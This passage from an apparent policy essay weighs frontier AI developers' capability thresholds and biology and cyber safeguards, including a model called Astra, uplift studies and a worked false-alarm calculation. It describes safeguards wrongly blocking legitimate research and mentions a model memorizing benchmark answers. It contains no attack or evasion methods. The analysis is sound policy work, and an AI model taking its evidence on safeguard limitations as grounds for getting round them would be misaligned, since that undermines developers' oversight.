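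OpenAI has since answered part of the criticism by publishing indicative thresholds for its novice-level and expert-level biology tests and for some of its AI-research tests, so readers can see which ones Astra exceeded. But OpenAI treats these thresholds as a guide, and Astra's biology results were easy to classify because it exceeded three of the four novice-level thresholds and none of the expert-level ones. If a model exceeded two of the four expert-level thresholds, readers couldn't tell from the numbers alone whether OpenAI would call it Critical.

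OpenAI can also replace its tests. It had good reasons to retire the two flawed expert-level biology tests, but each time a company retires a test, it also removes one of the results it had said would worry it. Anthropic has gone less far, and its declaration about AI research depended on forecasts outsiders can't see.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to ask outsiders to verify companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. She would rather have companies and outside investigators publish far more of the underlying evidence. Other companies could then copy methods that work, scientists without a financial interest could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see whether the evaluators did a good job. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

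A company could publish a provisional rule before testing and explain any departure from it afterwards. This would make it harder to move the threshold once the scores were in, but still leave room for judgement if the test turned out to be flawed. A strict rule based on ExploitBench would have counted answers that Astra had memorized as proof of skill, and one based on a test with impossible tasks might never take effect.

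### The case against precaution

Safeguards on a model that adds no danger have drawbacks but no safety benefit, and sceptics think biology safeguards have often been of this kind. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the evidence at the end of 2024 in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and found it thin. They identified four studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. The first, with students, had no comparison group using only the internet. A RAND study with 45 participants found no statistically significant uplift, and neither did OpenAI's GPT-4 trial. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3, but didn't give the sample size or enough detail to judge whether the result was significant. The contractor Gryphon Scientific took part in the last three studies.

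Peppin and colleagues also objected that planning is only an early stage. An attacker still has to obtain materials, then make, test and release the agent. The researchers knew of no study that connected better information to success at these later stages. They recommended studying every stage and giving more attention to AI tools built specifically for biology.

They were right that the evidence for danger was weak, but they also concluded that chatbots didn't meaningfully increase the risk, which small studies without significant results can't establish. Later evidence has also weakened their argument about information. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), 46 experts in biosecurity and biology had predicted that AI wouldn't match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030, but later testing found that it already had.

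The argument about the whole chain has held up much better. A sceptic in 2026 can point to Active Site's trial, in which novices did no better overall with AI. The trial provides evidence from the later stages of the chain, which Peppin and colleagues had asked for. But it was small and used models from 2025, so it doesn't show that today's safeguards are unnecessary.

Astra's safeguards can slow or stop harmless work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. OpenAI warned that they would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a flagged task stops for a customer using Astra through OpenAI's programming interface.

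False alarms are hard to avoid when real attacks are rare. Suppose people have ten million conversations about biology with a model, and 100 of them are serious attempts to make a weapon. A filter that catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly blocks only 0.5% of the other conversations will block 95 attempts and about 50,000 legitimate conversations. More than 99.8% of the conversations it blocks will be legitimate. Some of them may be about vaccine research, which the filter could slow down.

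The benefit of restricting a model may also be temporary. If a downloadable model reaches the same ability four to seven months later, as AISI estimates for cyber, determined attackers can wait for it. Defenders can use those months to repair software, but only if the restrictions don't block their access to the model too.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company's strict biological safeguards in a reply quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He says that Anthropic adopted them at considerable commercial cost because of worrying results in uplift trials, and that it has blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Some people may therefore be trying to make such weapons, but the blocked attempts don't show that any of them would have succeeded, with or without the model.

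### Safeguards take months to build

The best reply to the sceptics is that developers can't add safeguards immediately once they have proof. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of outperforming its bug bounty, and it completed that goal on 6 October, about seven and a half months later. That project only tested filters that already existed. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would triple in that time.

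OpenAI prepared Astra for release much faster, within about a month of saying that it couldn't rule out Critical. But it was building on protections it had been improving since February, when it released its first model with High cyber ability. Even so, it had to delay parts of Astra's development. A company without existing protections would have faced a longer delay, or a strong temptation to release the model anyway.

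This is a good argument for building safeguards early, but a weaker one for applying them to everyone early. A developer could run a new filter for some months without letting it block anything, record what it would have blocked, and have experts check a sample. If the evidence of danger became stronger, the filter would be ready, and the developer would already know how much legitimate research it would interrupt. This approach is less suitable for a model that may already be dangerous, because the filter wouldn't block any real attacks during the trial.
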